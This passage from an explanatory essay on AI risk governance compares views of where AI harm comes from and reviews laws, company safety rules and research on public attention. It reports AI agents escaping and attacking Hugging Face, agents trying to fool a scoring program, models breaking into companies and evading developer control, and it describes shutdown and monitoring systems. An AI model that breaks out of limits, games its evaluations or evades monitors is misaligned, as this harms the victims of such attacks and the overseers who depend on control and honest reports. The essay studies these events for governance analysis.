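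| Alignment research | Makes products more reliable, but matters less than outside controls | Top priority, because other safeguards may fail without it |
| Competition policy | Prevent monopolies and keep many developers in business | Let rivals agree to slow down |
| Liability | Makes careless companies pay for harm they could have prevented | Helps with smaller harms, but comes too late for a catastrophe |
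| Limits on access | Often harmful, because defenders and small firms need the models too | Necessary for the most dangerous models |
| Limits on training | Seldom needed, because most harm comes from use | Necessary if a model can be dangerous before release |
| Likely to miss | Harm that begins in a laboratory, or in a system nobody misused | Surveillance, job losses and other harms from obedient systems |

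The two columns conflict less in practice than they seem to. AI Futures Project points out that most serious proposals for limits apply to large companies or take the form of treaties, so they could reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, which is a large omission because governments may resist limits on civilian developers whose models their armed forces use.

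### How a framing sets the agenda

Google DeepMind's safety plan shows that how risks are classified can determine who works on them. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes, which they expect ordinary testing to handle, and structural risks, which often need a separate approach for each problem. The remaining work is mostly for a laboratory's own engineers. They would first try to train a model with the right goals. In case that failed, they would also restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an untrusted insider. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar restrictions and monitoring, although their view of AI is very different.

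Limiting a developer's plan to technical work is sensible if somebody else deals with the structural risks. But a leading developer also helps to create those risks, since it decides how quickly to release its models and what to ask of governments. Shah and colleagues themselves warn of a race to the bottom on safety and call technical solutions only half the picture. A purely technical plan can't cover when the company should let a rival go first.

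In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to AI companies calling the agents that attacked Hugging Face "rogue". They argue that investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions "risk building the company’s defense for it". By then, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were all investigating the attack. These investigators need evidence about both the model's behaviour and management's decisions. Messages between managers could explain why OpenAI resumed testing, but the agents' transcripts were needed to show that most of the agents were trying to fool the scoring program.

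### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

OpenAI responded to the escapes largely with organisational changes. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

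During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out. If a research model reaches the internet, an automated system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Once someone orders a halt, a system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. But in September, after the automatic shutdown failed, staff took two and a half hours to stop a model. Control Room also stops the most advanced research models if it breaks down itself, a kind of fail-safe that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it doesn't.

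OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new abilities make AI models harder to vouch for than aircraft or nuclear plants.

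These rules change how organisations behave, but the problem begins partly in the model. They should make an escape rarer, shorter and less harmful, but they don't change the goal a model has learned. The CoinRun system learned to run to the end of a level rather than fetch the coin, and it could have passed every review if the reviewers had tested it only on levels with the coin at the end. A safety case can miss a wrong goal in the same way when nobody knows which new situation will reveal it.

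The rules are also voluntary, and they slow OpenAI down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company now wants all leading developers to prove their safeguards work before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. Shared rules would address the pressure to race, but would need some of the cooperation between rivals that antitrust law discourages.

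### How the law combines the two views

When AI Futures Project wrote its reply, it counted no laws against catastrophic misalignment. California passed one shortly afterwards, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is a far lower threshold than most researchers use. The model must also do at least one of three things:

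- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first item is misuse, which fits the amplifier view. The third is close to what the independent-cause view predicts, and the second could fit either view. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the second and third, but nothing published so far suggests damage near $1 billion. The California Attorney General's suit over the attack relies on unfair competition and nuisance law.

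The definition leaves out most slow or scattered harms. Robodebt raised unlawful debts worth roughly US$1.2 billion through hundreds of thousands of separate decisions, but it used no advanced model. Even if an advanced model had made those decisions, the debts would probably not have counted as a single incident.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so a developer may have to consider some structural harms too.

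OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) addresses the Californian and European rules together. According to OpenAI, it covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, which might evade human oversight. Fear of AI agents has therefore led to governance of internal use, which people who worry mainly about deployment might have overlooked.

### What both sides can support

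Narayanan and Kapoor call some measures "no regret" because they would help whichever view is right. AI Futures Project supports many of these measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

Incident reports can reveal both a careless company and a fault that many models share. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into didn't know until Anthropic told them, so the developer may be the only one able to report. SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to the state, but mainly those that involve death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company could decide that many escapes don't qualify. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. A useful report would describe what the agent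 did, which matters more if AI itself causes the harm, and what staff already knew, which matters more if AI amplifies human and institutional failures.

Outside auditors can check whether managers followed their own rules and whether a model behaves as its developer claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI chose to invite them, so it could presumably also end the arrangement. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

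Whistleblowers matter on both views because the important evidence, whether an ignored warning or a worrying test result, usually stays inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger. An employee who reported that a chatbot was flattering its users might have to rely on other laws.

### The conflict over open models

Open-weight models divide the two sides more sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them because this spreads power, lets independent researchers look for faults and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. They admit that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control. AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving closed ones alone, but it doubts that wider access makes governments better at handling a crisis. It argues by analogy that, after a terrorist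 attack, a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily if it had to deal with a few large banks rather than thousands of cryptocurrencies.

Both sides can cite the autumn's cyberattacks. Criminals used cheap open models, but small firms could use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. Restricting the models would hurt those firms immediately, while determined criminals might still get access illegally, as some already do with commercial models.

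As a compromise, developers could delay the open release of a dangerous model until defenders have had time to use it. The delay would help with software flaws that companies can fix in a few weeks, but it would help much less if the model had the wrong goals and nobody discovered them in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is harder after an open release because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days.

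## Does attention to one kind of risk take attention from the other?

People who disagree about where AI's dangers come from often accuse each other of drawing attention away from the dangers that matter. Some say talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, while others say focusing on present harm leaves people unprepared for a catastrophe.

### The two accusations

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it. A reply came three days later from four researchers known for a 2021 paper that compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them.

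Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that it is dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Their examples included exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They also objected that language about powerful digital minds "misattributes agency", and said the builders should be accountable.

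The statement makes one claim about causes, the amplifier view, and another about attention. Either could be true without the other, since one real danger can draw attention away from another. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked three years later. The attack makes it harder to call a loss of control imaginary, but it doesn't show whether warnings about loss of control took attention away from other problems.

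The philosopher Huw Price made the opposite complaint in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. An online post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, lists blunter replies. One is that the complaint about distraction is itself a distraction from possible extinction. Another is that laws already cover present harms, but few address threats on that scale.

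More moderate versions of the argument are about priorities. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to superintelligence getting "outsized attention" while today's models urgently need governing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for dealing with more urgent harms first, especially when researchers have limited resources.

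### Does reading about extinction make people worry less about other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first accusation in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content rather than tone.

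Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
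| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An effect of +0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, since that many will produce some false positives. Only the two effects on existential harm and the first study's +0.18 remained clearly significant after the correction. The +0.18 goes against the distraction claim, because people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of immediate harm.

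The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance. The fall didn't recur in the third study, where the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely there, although a small one remains possible. In all groups of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

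These experiments measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, not of years of news coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Front-page space is limited, however, so a story about one danger can displace a story about another. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The reverse accusation, that discussing present risks distracts from long-term ones, has had less testing, since the article's main analysis covers only the effects of extinction headlines.

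Later research suggests that extinction attracts less public attention than other AI harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, reports a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026 that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about jobs as well.

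### Money, staff and legislative time

People can worry about two risks at once, but a regulator with one team would find it harder to investigate two companies at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that one risk simply distracts individuals from the other, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

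A smaller share of funding can still be a larger amount of money. Suppose a research funder spends $80 million on present harms and $20 million on catastrophic risks, then responds to alarm about catastrophic risks by splitting its budget equally between the two. If the budget is still $100 million, work on present harms loses $30 million. If the alarm persuades the government to double the budget, that work gains $20 million, although its share falls from 80% to 50%. A parliament can't double the number of days in a session, so the two kinds of risk are more likely to compete for legislative time, except where one measure, such as incident reporting, helps with both.

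Laws and policies give some indication of where that time has gone. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, used an AI model to classify over 950 governance documents by the risks they cover. Security weaknesses and a lack of transparency were among the most covered risks. The least covered included harm from interactions between AI agents and the loss of value of human work such as art and writing. Interactions between agents contributed to July's attack on Hugging Face, and many artists already complain that their work is losing value, so neither side has obviously received more attention.

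The documents are mostly American federal proposals, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which publishes the *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model tended to overstate how much they cover. The preliminary results also put "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but the Initiative withdraws that finding because the model misunderstood the category.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 governance measures against 29 kinds of risk, from 0 if a measure ignored the risk to 3 if it included both safeguards and enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks went almost entirely unaddressed. We'd expect this result if fear of catastrophe had crowded those risks out, but also if lawmakers had never done much about them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare the same legislatures and funders before and after warnings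 of extinction became prominent in 2023, preferably alongside others where the warnings had less influence.

### What do lists of risks count?

Many organisations have published lists of AI's risks, which show what their writers noticed. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) combined 74 of these lists into a database of 1,725 risks. Where a list gave enough detail, they recorded whether its writers attributed the risk to a decision or action by an AI system, to one by a human, or to something else, such as an interaction between the two. The split was 42% AI, 38% human and 21% other (the total is 101% because of rounding).

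The first version of the database, in August 2024, had a wider gap, with 51% of risks attributed to AI and 34% to humans, according to MIT Sloan. The gap narrowed because the researchers added 31 lists, not because AI became less dangerous, and a different selection of lists could change the figures again.

These percentages are easy to misuse. A minor risk that appears in ten lists can count ten times as much as a danger that could kill everyone but appears in only one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database doesn't capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. The split also depends on which of several necessary causes each list's writers chose to name. And the database's "AI" category is much broader than what the independent-cause view means by AI as a cause. If a hiring program rejects women because past managers did, the harm could be classed as caused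 by AI because the program made the decision, although an amplifier theorist would blame the managers' prejudice.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of reported incidents were intentional, compared with 35% of the risks in the published lists. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. These findings fit the amplifier view, but only 2% of the incidents happened before deployment. Outsiders seldom hear about what goes wrong inside a laboratory, so the tracker probably misses many events of the kind the independent-cause view predicts.

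Expert ratings at least reflect severity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). Their average estimate, assuming organisations took no new precautions, was about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals and 18% for the concentration of power.

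Those two estimates are almost equal, although one risk is central to the independent-cause view and the other to the amplifier view. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers both misuse and misalignment and so doesn't support one view over the other. But experts gave estimates only for risks they knew well, so the averages don't show that the same people worried about both. When every expert had to pick three top concerns from the whole list, no more than 27% picked any one risk.

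### What are the two sides disagreeing about?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where arguments about AI diverge. They used transcripts of long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, dating from April 2018 to March 2026. Two AI models independently broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third compared their work and settled the final version. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions.

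The models then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, including those of guests who had never met. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For nearly all of these, the models found premises that clashed and identified which clashes were "roots", meaning they didn't depend on any other clash.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are an example. LeCun thinks the danger is manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which underlie the rest. The first is predictive, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is causal, about whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent. The third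 is factual, about whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when there is no second chance.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | About 5% | About 4% |

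The two sides disagreed mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less often about what would be good or bad. Facts made up the largest share of their arguments but caused relatively little of the disagreement.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the cause of harm each speaker described. Eight speakers said the risk came from human misuse and denied that AI has a will of its own. Four said the real risk was that AI would amplify existing social and economic harms. The study counts both groups as optimists because they doubted that AI itself threatens human survival. Some pessimists also feared human misuse. Seven feared that AI would let a few people control everyone else, and three feared that it would help malicious people cause a catastrophe. By comparison, 12 speakers expected a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out or displace humanity.

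Four guests also said that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and takes attention from real concerns, while six said that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety.

The guests of one podcast don't represent experts in general, let alone the gig workers and artists whom Gebru and colleagues wanted to hear from. The AI models may also have misinterpreted what the guests said. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and fully accepted 196, but they didn't check the later sorting of disagreements by type. In 76% of cases, the models had to supply at least one unstated premise. Speakers were most likely to leave out their values, so the 11.1% depends heavily on how accurately the models inferred them.

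The method also leaves out most of the dispute over attention, because Koçak and colleagues told the models not to count a difference of emphasis as a disagreement. If two people accept that AI might cause both mass unemployment and extinction, but disagree about which governments should address first, their dispute would usually not be counted. It could well be about values, such as how much weight to give people suffering now against a larger number who might die later.

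Still, roughly 85% of the root disagreements concerned causes, forecasts or facts, so evidence could in principle reduce them, though perhaps not quickly. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and converged very little. They expect their method to be more useful to people who haven't made up their minds. Experts who have made up their minds may also not know the other side's case. Field found that those least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe, though this could be because people who aren't worried don't read about it.

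Some of the causal disagreements are also much easier to test than others. Researchers can measure how often one AI system catches another misbehaving, and LeCun's case depends partly on the result, but nobody can safely test whether humanity would get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence.
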